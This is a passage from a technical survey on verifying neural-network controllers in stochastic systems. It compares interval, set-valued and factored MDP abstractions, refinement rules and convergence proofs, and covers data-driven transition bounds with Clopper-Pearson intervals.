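Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for any choice of groups, every distribution allowed by the set-valued model is also allowed by the multi-interval model. The probability of a group $G$ meets the lower limit because every noise piece whose reachable set lies inside $G$ puts all its probability there, and it meets the upper limit because a piece whose reachable set does not intersect $G$ puts none there. Interval and two-layer models are special cases of the multi-interval model, so the set-valued model is at least as tight as all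 of them.

The ordering assumes that all the models use the same cells, noise pieces and reachable sets, and that the intervals come from counting noise pieces. An interval MDP that uses the Gaussian formula instead can be tighter than a set-valued model with coarse noise pieces. In the earlier Gaussian example, the formula's interval for the target cell was 0.04 wide, while a set-valued model with cuts at multiples of 0.5 leaves a range of 0.48. Imposing both kinds of constraint is sound, but the adversary's problem then becomes a general linear program.

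For a fixed network, shrinking the ambiguity set never loosens the upper or lower bound on the failure probability. Gracia and Lahijanian state the same for controller synthesis, but their proof does not account for the fact that the chosen strategy may change when the model is tightened. Suppose the interval model gives success probabilities of $[0.50, 0.90]$ for going left and $[0.55, 0.60]$ for going right. Synthesis selects right because its lower bound is higher. If a tighter model raises the lower bound for left to 0.58, synthesis selects left, and the upper bound rises from 0.60 to 0.90. The guaranteed probability has improved, but the new interval $[0.58, 0.90]$ does not lie inside $[0.55, 0.60]$.

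### Precision, memory and time

Gracia and Lahijanian measured all four models on the same partitions. In two of their problems, the task is to find a controller that steers a vehicle to a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. In the third, which is closest to verifying a fixed neural policy, the task is to check a given temperature controller for four rooms over 15 steps. The gap is the difference between the upper and lower probabilities, averaged over the cells, and the time includes both building and solving the model.

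| Problem | Model | Gap | Memory (GB) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 variables, 5,625 cells | interval | 0.048 | 0.58 | 19 |
| | two-layer | 0.035 | 0.63 | 62 |
| | multi-interval | 0.023 | 0.86 | 68 |
| | set-valued | 0.020 | 0.21 | 5 |
| Vehicle, 3 variables, 27,000 cells | interval | 0.885 | 0.63 | 7 |
| | two-layer | 0.884 | 0.63 | 20 |
| | multi-interval | 0.740 | 1.23 | 359 |
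| | set-valued | 0.558 | 0.49 | 12 |
| Four rooms, 20,736 cells | interval | 0.150 | 0.20 | 2 |
| | two-layer | 0.150 | 0.21 | 3 |
| | multi-interval | 0.102 | 0.83 | 149 |
| | set-valued | 0.021 | 0.54 | 7 |

The set-valued model had the smallest gap in every case. With four rooms, its gap was a seventh of the interval model's, but it took about four times as long and needed almost three times the memory. With two rooms, it needed only half the interval model's memory. Its relative memory use rose because groups contain more cells when there are more variables. Even a reachable set smaller than a cell can touch four cells in two dimensions and 16 in four, and the model stores a list of these cells for each noise piece.

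Changing the model can reduce the gap more than refining the grid does. For the two-variable vehicle, the set-valued model with 2,025 cells had a gap of 0.033 after less than two minutes. The interval model with 5,625 cells took ten times as long and still had a larger gap.

The multi-interval model is slow because the adversary must solve a general linear program for every cell and action. On the three-variable vehicle, it finished within six hours with 37 noise pieces but not with 65. Gracia and Lahijanian wrote all the code in MATLAB and ran it on one processor thread, so the comparison between models is fair. An optimised interval solver would take much less time than the table shows.

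Even the best model can leave a considerable gap. For the three-variable vehicle, raising the number of noise pieces to 101 reduced the set-valued gap to 0.260. The guaranteed success probability then averaged 0.707 over randomly selected starting cells, while simulated runs from those cells succeeded 91 percent of the time.

### One set of intervals for each variable

In a grid, every cell combines one interval from each variable. If the noise is independent across variables, the probability of moving from one cell to another is a product of factors, one per variable. An ordinary interval MDP multiplies the bounds on these factors and stores the result for every pair of cells. Mathiesen and colleagues introduce the orthogonally decoupled interval MDP, which stores the bounds on each factor instead. The adversary must then choose one distribution per variable, and the cell probabilities are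 products of the probabilities under these distributions. Later publications call a slightly more general version a factored interval MDP.

The example below uses intervals from their paper. The system moves up with a probability $u$ between 0.4 and 0.5 and otherwise down. Independently, it moves left with a probability $l$ between 0.6 and 0.8 and otherwise right. Suppose it fails in the upper left and lower right cells. The failure probability is

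$$u\,l + (1-u)(1-l),$$

which is at most 0.5 within these limits.

Multiplying the limits gives the following intervals:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | [0.24, 0.40] | [0.08, 0.20] |
| Down | [0.30, 0.48] | [0.10, 0.24] |

The adversary can now assign 0.40 to the upper left cell, 0.22 to the lower right, and the minimum to the other two, which gives a failure probability of 0.62. No pair of up and left probabilities produces this distribution, because 0.40 in the upper left requires $u = 0.5$ and $l = 0.8$, which would give the lower left cell 0.40 instead of 0.30.

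The exact maximum is harder to compute for the structured model because it involves products of unknown probabilities. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore apply the sorting method to one variable at a time. In the worst case over left–right distributions, the failure probability is 0.8 if the system moves up and 0.4 if it moves down. The worst value of $u$ is 0.5, so the bound is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$.

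This bound is sound but not exact, because it uses $l = 0.8$ after a move up and $l = 0.6$ after a move down. Treating the variables in the opposite order gives 0.54. Both bounds are valid, so a program can compute both and keep the smaller.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) applies a tighter method, McCormick envelopes, which are linear bounds on a product of two unknowns. Because $0.5 - u$ and $l - 0.6$ are never negative, their product is not negative either, which gives

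$$u\,l \;\le\; 0.5\,l + 0.6\,u - 0.3.$$

Substituting this into the failure probability gives a bound of $0.4 + 0.2u$, which is at most 0.5, the exact answer. Mathiesen reports that recursive McCormick relaxations are exact in many cases and only slightly slower than multiplying the intervals and sorting.

### What the structured model saves

With $n$ variables and $m$ intervals per variable, an ordinary model stores up to $2m^{2n}$ numbers per action, and the structured model stores $2nm^{n+1}$. For four variables with ten intervals each, the ordinary model stores up to 200 million numbers per action and the structured model stores 800,000. For the six-variable linear system from the previous section, the structured model's measured size was 4,682 times smaller than the ordinary model's would have been.

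The saving can be larger still if each variable depends on only a few others. Mathiesen gives an extreme example with 14 variables that do not influence each other, each divided into two intervals. An ordinary interval model stores 537 million numbers, the structured model stores about 918,000, and a factored model that uses the independence stores only 112. A neural controller usually takes the whole state as input, so any variable that the action directly affects depends on all the others. A cart's position, however, may still depend only on its previous position and speed. In all these models, robust value iteration still has to store a value for every cell.

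The average guaranteed probabilities over ten steps show how much precision the structured model adds on the same grid. Adams and colleagues' method multiplies the bounds on the factors, while IMPaCT searches directly for the lowest and highest probability of reaching each cell.

| System | Variables | Structured | Adams and colleagues | IMPaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building temperature | 4 | 0.263 | 0.090 | 0.174 |
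| Car with dynamics learned from data | 3 | 0.362 | 0.216 | cannot model it |
| Car parking | 2 | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Robot reaching a goal | 2 | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.890 |

Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the structured model is never looser than an interval model with multiplied limits, but their proof does not cover intervals computed directly for each pair of cells. On the robot, IMPaCT's guarantee was up to 0.006 higher in some cells because IMPaCT does not enclose the possible means in a box.

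An ordinary MDP with a separate allowance for the grid error can use memory more efficiently in two dimensions. On the car-parking problem over 100 steps, SySCoRe, a tool that works this way, had an average error of 0.006 with 360,000 cells and 115 megabytes of memory. The structured model had an error of 0.011 and used 280 megabytes, but it needed only 10,000 cells, an advantage that matters more as the number of variables grows. SySCoRe could not build grids for more than two variables.

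*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) compared structured and ordinary interval models built from samples of unknown systems. The structured models used 2.6 to 4.6 times less memory with two variables, 15.4 times less with three and 23.6 times less with four. For a three-variable vehicle, the structured model raised the guaranteed success probability from 56 to 76 percent with 5,000 samples per cell and action, and from 86 to 92 percent with 25,000. Part of this gain is statistical, because the structured model has fewer probabilities to estimate. For a four-variable robot, the ordinary model needed 80 gigabytes, which did not fit on the computer. The structured model used 3.4 gigabytes and guaranteed success with a probability of up to 87 percent.

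### Noise that links the variables

The structured model is unsound if the variables share a source of randomness. Suppose a single coin flip moves position and speed either both up or both down. Each variable moves up with probability 0.5, so multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.25 that both move up. The true probability is 0.5, so if failure requires both to move up, the computed bound on the failure probability is too low.

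A randomised neural policy creates this kind of link, because a single random action can change several variables. One way to handle it is Mathiesen and colleagues' model for mixtures of Gaussians, which builds one structured model per component and lets the adversary choose the component weights within intervals. For a randomised policy, each action can be one component, and the bounds on the network's action probabilities give the weight intervals. For each action, the remaining noise must still be independent across variables.

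### Losses that remain

The next table matches each remedy to the losses it reduces and those it leaves.

| Remedy | Reduces | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter network bounds | slack in the action limits | lost dependence, boxes, separate intervals, new point at every step |
| Bounding network and physics together | lost dependence, some slack | boxes, separate intervals, new point at every step |
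| Octagons or other slanted shapes | enclosure in boxes | network slack, separate intervals, new point at every step |
| Multi-interval and set-valued models | separate intervals | network slack, lost dependence, boxes, new point at every step |
| Structured models | separate intervals across variables | separate intervals within one variable, and the other four losses |

In the five-piece example, if all six cells lie along one variable, the structured model has the same intervals as the ordinary one. With failure in cells 1, 2 and 3, its bound is still 1, compared with 0.6 for the set-valued model.

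The precision of a set-valued model depends on how tight its reachable sets are. Suppose loose network bounds extend the reachable set of the fourth noise piece into cell 3. The adversary can then send that piece to a failing cell, and the bound rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

The adversary can also pick a different point of the source cell for each noise piece within the same step. Suppose two equally likely pieces cause failure, the first only from the left half of the cell and the second only from the right half. Every real state fails with probability 0.5, but the set-valued bound is 1. Cutting the noise more finely leaves the bound at 1, whereas splitting the cell in the middle gives the exact value. Gracia and Lahijanian proved in 2026 that set-valued bounds converge under such refinement, a guarantee that interval models built from reachable sets lack.

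An analyst can find the main source of lost precision by changing one part of the calculation at a time. The first step is to replace the network bounds with the range of outputs at many sampled points, which is at least as narrow as any range a sound method could prove. The resulting failure bound is not a guarantee, but if it is hardly lower than before, a better network verifier will not help. The analyst can then solve a set-valued model with the same cells and reachable sets to measure how much precision is lost by using separate intervals. If the failure bound from that model is also too high, the analyst needs smaller or better-shaped regions.

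## Refinement: which regions to split, and whether the bounds converge

When the upper bound on the failure probability is above the required threshold, analysts usually split regions and rebuild the model. A refinement rule determines which region to split, in which direction, at which point, and when to stop. Every model built during refinement is sound, so a poor choice slows the analysis but never invalidates the result. For a fixed network, an analyst who runs out of time can keep the lowest upper bound found so far.

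### What it costs to split everything

The simplest rule halves every region in every direction. With 100 cells per variable, a grid for four variables has 100 million cells, and an interval MDP may need a lower and an upper probability for every pair of cells. Storing these bounds for all $10^{16}$ pairs would take 160 petabytes at 16 bytes per pair. Each halving of the cell width multiplies the number of pairs by 16 in two dimensions and by 256 in four.

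Splitting only where the bounds are loose avoids much of this. Suppose they are loose only along the line $x_1 = 1/3$ in a unit square, and the analyst wants cells of width 1/64 there. A uniform grid has 4,096 cells, while splitting only the cells that the line crosses, in both directions each time, gives 190 after six rounds. In four dimensions, the same procedure gives 561,736 cells instead of 16.8 million. The number is still large because the set $x_1 = 1/3$ is then three-dimensional. The direction of the cuts matters even more in this example. Halving cells only along $x_1$ isolates that set with seven cells in any number of dimensions.

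Real boundaries are rarely so simple, and the savings are smaller. In the car example of Adams and colleagues, for instance, the saving is a factor of about five.

### Splitting where the action probabilities vary

Bacci and Parker's 2022 rule for randomised policies depends only on the network. It replaced a simpler rule in Bacci and Parker's program from 2020. The newer program applies the rule while it unfolds the model, before it computes any failure probability. For each region, it proceeds as follows:

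1. Draw 1,000 states from the region with the Hit & Run method, a random walk that repeatedly picks a random direction and then a random point along it inside the region. Run the network on each state.
2. Find the action whose sampled probabilities have the widest range. If this range exceeds the spread threshold $\varphi$, go to step 4.
3. Otherwise, compute the limits for the whole region by mixed-integer programming. If no action's range exceeds $\varphi$, accept the region and stop.
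4. For each direction of the template, sort the samples by their position in that direction and score every possible cut between them.
5. Split the region at the cut with the best score over all directions, but keep both slices above a minimum width. Repeat the procedure for both.

The score is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how well probabilities match a yes-or-no classification. Let $p_1, \dots, p_m$ be the probabilities of the chosen action at the sorted samples. A cut after sample $k$ has the score

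$$H(k) = -\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{i \le k} \ln p_i + \sum_{i > k} \ln(1 - p_i)\Big),$$

and the lowest score is the best. It is low when the network usually picks the action before the cut and rarely picks it after. For four samples with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the three possible cuts score 0.54, 0.20 and 0.41, so the program cuts in the middle. Boxes and octagons include the opposite of every direction, so the program also tries the samples in reverse order.

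Samples with a probability above 0.5 score better before the cut, and those below 0.5 after it. If the probability falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.05 across a region, every sample belongs after the cut, so the best cut is at the region's edge. Bacci and Parker give more weight to samples with rare probabilities, but this does not help here because every sample still scores better after the cut. Bacci's thesis addresses this by stretching the sampled probabilities to fill the range from 0 to 1 before scoring. The cut then falls where the original probability is 0.225, halfway between the extremes, and each slice has about half the region's spread in probability.

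Sampling cannot make the result unsound, because the program accepts a region only after optimising over all of it. The position of the cut cannot make it unsound either, because the two slices cover the region wherever the cut lies.

If the samples miss something, refinement only takes longer. If an action's probability spikes in 0.1 percent of a region, 1,000 independent samples all miss the spike with probability 0.37. The optimisation then finds the spike and triggers a split, but the samples don't show where to cut, so isolating the spike may take several more splits.

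The rule's main weakness is that it ignores whether a region can lead to failure. It splits a region where the network's choice varies between two harmless actions, but leaves a region whole if the network behaves the same way throughout, even if only one corner leads to failure. A smaller threshold $\varphi$ applies to every region, including those where splitting doesn't help. For cruise control with unmerged boxes, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.33 reduced the failure bound from 0.17 to 0.040 but almost tripled the number of regions.

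### Splitting where the bounds are far apart

Lahijanian and colleagues use the gap between the upper and lower probabilities of meeting the requirement. A region is undecided if the required threshold lies between the two. Their rule has four steps:

1. Solve the model and take the undecided region with the widest gap.
2. Find all the regions that the system can reach from there within the horizon, except those that definitely violate the requirement.
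3. Among these, split the region that has the widest transition interval.
4. Rebuild the affected part of the model, solve it again, and repeat until every undecided region has a gap below a chosen target.

Lahijanian and colleagues split a region according to where the system can move from each state. They first separate the states from which the system is certain to enter one particular neighbouring region, because that transition then has probability exactly 1. If there are no such states, they separate the states that can reach the neighbour from those that can't. If every state in the region can reach it, they divide the region into triangles.

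The rule was tested on linear systems with two variables and bounded noise, starting from 16 regions with a target gap of at most 0.05.

| Task | Final regions | Rounds | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid entering an obstacle at the next step | 310 | 88 | 4.8 |
| Reach a destination without hitting an obstacle | 1,163 | 371 | 51.4 |
| Second task, with a choice of three kinds of motion | 4,489 | 609 | 369.6 |

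Few regions were enough, but the calculation was slow. In the two verification tasks, most of the time was spent computing transition probabilities by numerical integration. With Gaussian noise and box-shaped cells, a formula replaces these integrals. Lahijanian and colleagues computed the limits from points spaced 0.01 apart in each region. Unlike Bacci and Parker's samples, these points determine the limits themselves, so the published intervals are approximations and could miss an extreme value.

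They also propose a way to avoid solving the model in every round. If every transition interval is at most $\varepsilon$ wide and every region has at most $N$ successors, they prove that the gap after $k$ steps is at most $\varepsilon(N + N^2 + \dots + N^k)$. The analyst can then split regions until this bound is below the target. But with ten successors and six steps, guaranteeing a gap of 0.05 this way would require intervals narrower than $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

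A tighter bound holds because two distributions in the same ambiguity set differ by at most $N\varepsilon/2$ in the probability of any event, and these differences at most add up over the steps. The gap is therefore at most $kN\varepsilon/2$, so intervals of width 0.0016 are enough in the same example.

### Splitting along the likely paths

In *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, Dutreix and Coogan also take into account how likely the system is to reach each region. Solving the model gives them two finite Markov chains, one with the best probabilities for meeting the requirement and one with the worst. From each undecided region, their program follows the paths of the best-case chain. Whenever a path reaches a region $q$, the score of $q$ rises by

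$$\Pr(\text{path}) \times \big(p_{\max}(q) - p_{\min}(q)\big),$$

which is the probability of the path times the gap between the best and worst cases from $q$. The program abandons a path when its probability becomes very small or when it reaches a region whose outcome no refinement can change. It then halves every region that scores above 10 percent of the highest score, along the region's longest side.

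Requirements without a deadline need an extra rule, because whether the system can stay in a group of regions forever may depend on transitions with a lower bound of 0, which the adversary can remove. When a path reaches such a group, the program gives the score to the regions with these transitions, since splitting them may show whether the system can stay.

The test system was a switch with two variables and two stable states. One requirement was that, with probability at least 0.8, the system stays in a certain area for at least two more steps whenever it enters. The program stopped once undecided regions covered less than 13 percent of the state space, which took 12 rounds and just under two hours and produced 3,531 regions. An earlier method by Dutreix and Coogan, which split every undecided region in each round, still had 21 percent of the state space undecided after 11 rounds and almost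 three hours.

Refining for a second requirement on the same system produced 4,845 regions and a very different partition. A partition refined for one requirement may therefore be a poor starting point for another. The threshold also affects how much refinement is needed. With a threshold of 0.8, a region with bounds of 0.79 and 0.81 is undecided, while one with bounds of 0.1 and 0.7 needs no further refinement.

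### The three rules on one model

Suppose the system starts in region S and moves to A, B or C with exactly known probabilities. The gap in the table is the difference between the upper and lower failure probabilities. The path score counts only paths from S.

| Region | Range of action probabilities | Widest transition interval | Probability of a visit | Gap | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
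| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

With a spread threshold of 0.5, Bacci and Parker's rule splits only A, although all of A's successors are equally safe. The rule of Lahijanian and colleagues, applied to S, also picks A because it has the widest transition interval. The path score correctly ignores A and ranks B above C. But S itself has the highest score, and splitting it would achieve nothing because its transition probabilities are already exact. A program can avoid this by skipping regions whose transition intervals have zero width.

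Scoring paths requires a solved model, which Bacci and Parker's program does not have while it is still unfolding. An analyst can combine the approaches by building a first model with a loose spread threshold, solving it, and splitting the regions with the highest path scores.

### When a finer partition gives a worse bound

Suppose that from every state in region $q$, the system moves to region A or region B with probability 0.5 each. Failure is certain from A and impossible from B, so both bounds on the failure probability from $q$ are 0.5. Now suppose the analyst splits A and B into left and right halves but leaves $q$ whole, and that the system always enters a left half from the left half of $q$ and a right half from the right half. The probability of moving from $q$ to each of the four new regions then has the interval $[0, 0.5]$. The adversary can put all the probability on the two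 halves of A or on the two halves of B, so the bounds widen to 0 and 1.

Dutreix and Coogan explain that this happens because the upper limits for the two halves of a region can add up to more than the upper limit for the whole. In this example, halving $q$ as well restores the exact answer. But the example also contradicts a step in the 2015 argument by Lahijanian and colleagues that gap-driven refinement always reaches its target. They reason that each split narrows the transition intervals, whereas here the interval for A had no width and those for its halves are 0.5 wide.

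Gracia and Lahijanian cite *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (2024) for the observation that finer partitions can loosen the bounds. However, finer partitions often help. In that paper's tests on a pendulum with limited torque, increasing the number of regions from 40,000 to 122,500 cut the average error from 0.440 to 0.108 with the same amount of data.

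### A condition that guarantees convergence

In April 2026, Gracia and Lahijanian proved when refinement brings both bounds to the true probability. Their condition concerns the size of the ambiguity sets, which they measure with the Wasserstein distance $\mathcal{W}$. This is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Shifting half the probability by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.005, while shifting it across the whole state space gives a large one. The ambiguity diameter is the largest distance between two distributions that the adversary can choose from the same safe region under the same choice:

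$$\phi(\eta) = \max_{q,\,c} \;\max_{p,\,p' \in \Gamma(q,c)} \mathcal{W}(p, p'),$$

where $\eta$ is half the diameter of the largest region. If $\phi(\eta)$ goes to zero as $\eta$ does, the lower and upper bounds converge to the true probability from every start state. This holds for every finite horizon and every requirement in linear temporal logic over finite runs. For controller synthesis, the bounds converge to the best probability that any controller can achieve.

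The proof makes three main assumptions about the system $x' = f(x, u, w)$:

- The safe set and the set of possible noise values are bounded and closed, and the boundaries of labelled areas have zero volume.
- The next state has a probability density with a finite maximum.
- The next state changes by at most $L$ times the change in the present state and the noise (Lipschitz continuity).

A ReLU network that outputs a motor force meets the last assumption if the physics does. A network that switches between a few actions violates it, because the next state jumps where the action changes. The pendulum, with three actions and no other noise, also violates the second assumption because it has only three possible next states. The theorem therefore does not cover the models that Bacci and Parker unfold.

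The density matters because a state just inside the failure set has failed, while one just outside may be safe. If the next state has a bounded density, it rarely lands very close to the edge of the set, so a small change in the current state changes the failure probability only slightly. Gracia and Lahijanian use this to show by induction that the true failure probability is a continuous function of the state at every step.

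The proof then bounds the error of one step of robust value iteration. Away from the edges, moving probability over a short distance hardly changes the expected value. Near an edge it can change the value a lot, but only a little probability is there. To carry probability across a strip of width $\epsilon$, the adversary has to move it at least $\epsilon$, so at most $\phi(\eta)/\epsilon$ of the total probability can cross. The proof makes the one-step error arbitrarily small by first choosing a thin enough strip and then small enough regions. The one-step errors add up over the horizon, so the total error also goes to zero.

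The theorem allows uneven partitions, but the largest region must keep shrinking. It does not cover rules that never split some regions, as may happen with the network-driven and path-based rules. It also gives no general rate of convergence, so the analyst cannot use it to calculate how many regions a given precision requires.

### Why set-valued models converge

The set-valued model that Gracia and Lahijanian adapted in 2025 meets the condition. For each noise piece, the adversary may only choose among the cells that this piece can reach. The source cell and the noise piece are each at most $2\eta$ across, so the reachable set is at most $4L\eta$ across. If the centre of each cell represents it, the distance from the reachable set to the centres adds at most $2\eta$. The adversary cannot move any probability farther than this, which gives

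$$\phi(\eta) \le (4L + 2)\,\eta.$$

A steep controller can make $L$ large. Under the formula, getting the ambiguity diameter below 0.1 requires an $\eta$ of 0.01 when $L = 2$ but about 0.00025 when $L = 100$.

### An interval model that never improves

Gracia and Lahijanian also prove that interval MDPs built from reachable sets can fail to converge. The intervals in these models come from counting the noise pieces that certainly lead into a target cell and those that might. The counterexample has a one-step horizon, a system that stretches some set of states, and noise that leads to the goal with probability 0.5.

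One example is the system $x' = 2x + w$, where the noise $w$ is equally likely to fall in $[1, 2]$ or $[-2, -1]$ and is uniform within each interval. The system starts in the cell $[0, h]$ and should reach the goal $[1, 3]$ in one step. For small $h$, it reaches the goal for every positive noise value and misses it for every negative one, so the true probability of reaching the goal is exactly 0.5.

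If the cells and noise pieces all have width $h = 0.1$, there are ten positive noise pieces, each with probability 0.05. The motion stretches the source cell to width 0.2, and the noise piece adds another 0.1, so every reachable set covers three cells. Since none fits into one cell, every lower limit is zero. Each piece adds its 0.05 to the upper limits of three cells, so the upper limits of the goal cells add up to $10 \times 3 \times 0.05 = 1.5$. The same is true on the negative side. The adversary can therefore put all or none of the probability in the goal, so the bounds are 0 and 1.

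With $h = 0.01$, there are 100 positive pieces with probability 0.005 each, and the upper limits again add up to 1.5. The bounds remain 0 and 1 for every smaller $h$. The adversary can always shift all the probability from one side to the other, a distance of almost 2, so the ambiguity diameter in the theorem does not go to zero.

The table compares this with an interval model that uses the exact minimum and maximum of each transition probability, and with the set-valued model.

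| Cell width | Intervals from reachable sets | Exact intervals | Set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0, 1] | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.5, 0.5] |
| 0.01 | [0, 1] | [0.49, 0.51] | [0.5, 0.5] |

In the set-valued model, a positive noise piece can only reach goal cells, so the adversary cannot affect the result. Exact intervals are also much better. The interval for a goal cell near the middle of the landing range has no width, because the system enters that cell with the same probability from every state in the source cell. Only the two cells at each end of the range have uncertain probabilities, and their share shrinks with $h$.

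The proof covers only stretching systems, but the problem can also occur in contracting ones. For $x' = 0.5x + w$ with the same noise, and noise pieces a tenth as wide as the cells, half of the reachable sets fit into one cell and the other half straddle two. The bounds are 0.25 and 0.75, however small the cells are.

Treating the whole goal as one cell gives the exact answer for this single step. Gracia and Lahijanian argue that the problem returns over longer horizons, because the system must first enter other cells from which it can reach the goal, and the intervals for those cells are loose in the same way.

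The experiments agree with the theory. In one, a controller had to bring a temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps while keeping it between 19 and 22. After eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 cells and 256 noise pieces, the set-valued bounds were within 0.02 of each other, while the interval bounds had not improved. In the other, a cart had 60 steps to reach a charging station, and had to dry off on a carpet first if it drove through water. The interval bounds were close to 0 and 1 in much of the state space, even on the finer grid. The noise in that experiment is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

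### What the counterexample leaves open

Gracia and Lahijanian claim the negative result only for this way of computing the intervals, not for interval MDPs in general. The proof assumes a uniform grid, though they expect the same effect on uneven ones. They also do not show that the ambiguity diameter must vanish for the bounds to converge, so an interval model that fails this condition may still give tight bounds for some requirements.

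They note that earlier interval models with the tightest possible limits, for example for systems with additive Gaussian noise, do converge. This is because the product $N\varepsilon$ in the bound $kN\varepsilon/2$ halves with every refinement. In one dimension, halving the cell width doubles the number $N$ of successors within a bounded domain, but it also halves the width of each target and the range of possible means, which makes the transition intervals about four times narrower. In $n$ dimensions, $N$ grows by a factor of $2^n$ and $\varepsilon$ shrinks by a factor of about $2^{n+1}$, so the product again halves.

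The same reasoning applies to a neural controller that outputs a force in a system with Gaussian noise, because the bounds on the network's output also tighten as the cell shrinks. A loose relaxation increases the number of cells needed for a given precision but does not prevent convergence. The ordinary interval model therefore suffices for Gaussian noise, but the set-valued model is the better choice when intervals have to be computed from noise pieces.

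## Abstractions built from data and camera images

The methods so far calculate the transition intervals from known physics and a known noise distribution. Often one of these is unknown. For example, nobody has an exact formula for the friction in a worn joint or the errors of an image-recognition network, but an analyst can observe both. The analyst must then estimate the intervals from samples, and the result holds only with a stated confidence.

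Samari and colleagues classify methods that build abstractions from data by how they generalize from a finite set of observations to unobserved cases. A method can use a statistical argument, a limit on how fast the system changes, or a known structure, such as a next state that always increases with the current one. The methods below use statistical arguments, limits on how fast the system changes, or both.

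### A bound and the confidence in it

A guarantee from data contains two probabilities, one inside the other:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\, p_k(s) \le b \ \text{ for every } s \in S_0 \Big] \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha.$$

The inner number $b$ bounds the failure probability and comes from robust value iteration, as before. The outer number $\alpha$ is the chance that the bound is wrong because the samples were unrepresentative.

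Suppose $b = 0.06$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. If the bound is right, at most 60 of 1,000 runs fail on average. The value of $\alpha$ applies to the data collection. If 100 laboratories each gathered their own samples and repeated the analysis, on average at most five would report a bound that is too low, and they could not tell this from their samples.

A bound on the failure probability and the probability that the bound is wrong should be of similar size. A failure bound of one in a million is of little use if there is a 5 percent chance that it is wrong.

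### From counts to an interval

Suppose an analyst starts the system 100 times in the same state, and it enters a certain cell 10 times. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a classical method from 1934, contains every transition probability that makes such a count reasonably likely. For $n$ hits in $N$ independent trials, its ends solve

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \binom{N}{i} \underline{P}^{\,i} (1-\underline{P})^{N-i} = \frac{\beta}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{N}{i} \overline{P}^{\,i} (1-\overline{P})^{N-i} = \frac{\beta}{2},$$

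where $\beta$ is the accepted chance that this one interval misses the true probability. With $\beta = 0.05$, the interval is [0.05, 0.18].

A model with 1,000 transitions has 1,000 such intervals, and at $\beta = 0.05$ up to 50 of them would be wrong on average. The soundness proof requires all of them to be right. The usual correction divides the overall error probability by the number of intervals, which here gives $\beta = 0.05/1{,}000 = 0.00005$. As with PT-LiRPA's sampled network limits, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, which is now at most 0.05. This holds even if the intervals share samples.

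| Hits | One interval alone | One of 1,000 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | [0.05, 0.18] | [0.02, 0.27] |
| 100 of 1,000 | [0.08, 0.12] | [0.07, 0.14] |

The correction roughly doubles the width of the intervals, and using ten times as many samples cuts that width to about a third. Lowering the overall error chance from 5 percent to one in a million widens the corrected intervals by only about 50 percent.

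The analyst cannot delete a transition just because its count is zero. If none of the 100 trials enters a cell, the corrected upper limit on the probability of entering that cell is still 0.10.

### Unknown dynamics

All these trials started in one state, but a transition interval must hold for every state in a region. Samples alone cannot guarantee this, because the system might behave quite differently a short distance away. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with a Lipschitz bound $L$, which limits how fast the dynamics can change. It studies systems of the form $x' = f(x,u) + w$, where $f$ and the distribution of the noise $w$ are both unknown but can be sampled separately.

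If a sample shows that $f(x,u) = x'$, then for every nearby state $y$ the value $f(y,u)$ lies within $L\,|x-y|$ of $x'$. Let $L = 0.5$, and let a sample at $x = 0.5$ give the noise-free next state 0.5. From every state between 0.4 and 0.6, the same input then leads to a point between 0.45 and 0.55. The analyst adds each sampled noise value to this range and compares the result with the target cell, here $[0,1]$:

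- Noise of 0.2 gives [0.65, 0.75], which lies inside the cell. The sample counts towards both ends of the transition interval.
- Noise of 0.5 gives [0.95, 1.05], which only touches the cell, so the sample counts towards the upper end alone.
- Noise of 0.8 gives [1.25, 1.35] and counts towards neither.

The lower end of the interval is the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for the first count, and the upper end is the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the second count. Skovbekk and colleagues use the same rule, but with noise pieces of known probability instead of sampled noise values.

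Nazeri and colleagues use the model to design a controller. Each action in the model steers the noise-free next state into a chosen target area. The program allows an action in a region only if it can show, using sampled inputs and the Lipschitz bound, that the action can be carried out from every small cell of the region.

In one experiment, a car has to reach a parking area, with no deadline, without hitting two obstacles or leaving a 20-by-20-unit square. With 40 regions per variable, the model had 1,602 states and 452,574 transitions, and took about 24 minutes to build and six seconds to solve. The table gives the guaranteed probability of success from one start state in this and two other experiments, each with an overall confidence of 95 percent. The last column uses intervals computed with an older method, the scenario approach.

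| System | 1,000 noise samples | 10,000 noise samples | 10,000 samples, older intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.343 | 0.761 | 0.732 |
| Damped oscillator | 0.225 | 0.471 | 0.437 |
| Car parking | 0.016 | 0.572 | 0.490 |

The car example shows how much the guarantee can depend on the number of samples. Each action has about 25 possible successors, so a typical transition has a probability of around 0.04. After the correction for 452,574 transitions, the interval for such a probability runs from about 0.015 to 0.08 with 1,000 samples, and from about 0.03 to 0.05 with 10,000. The adversary can exploit the width of these intervals at every step until the car reaches the goal.

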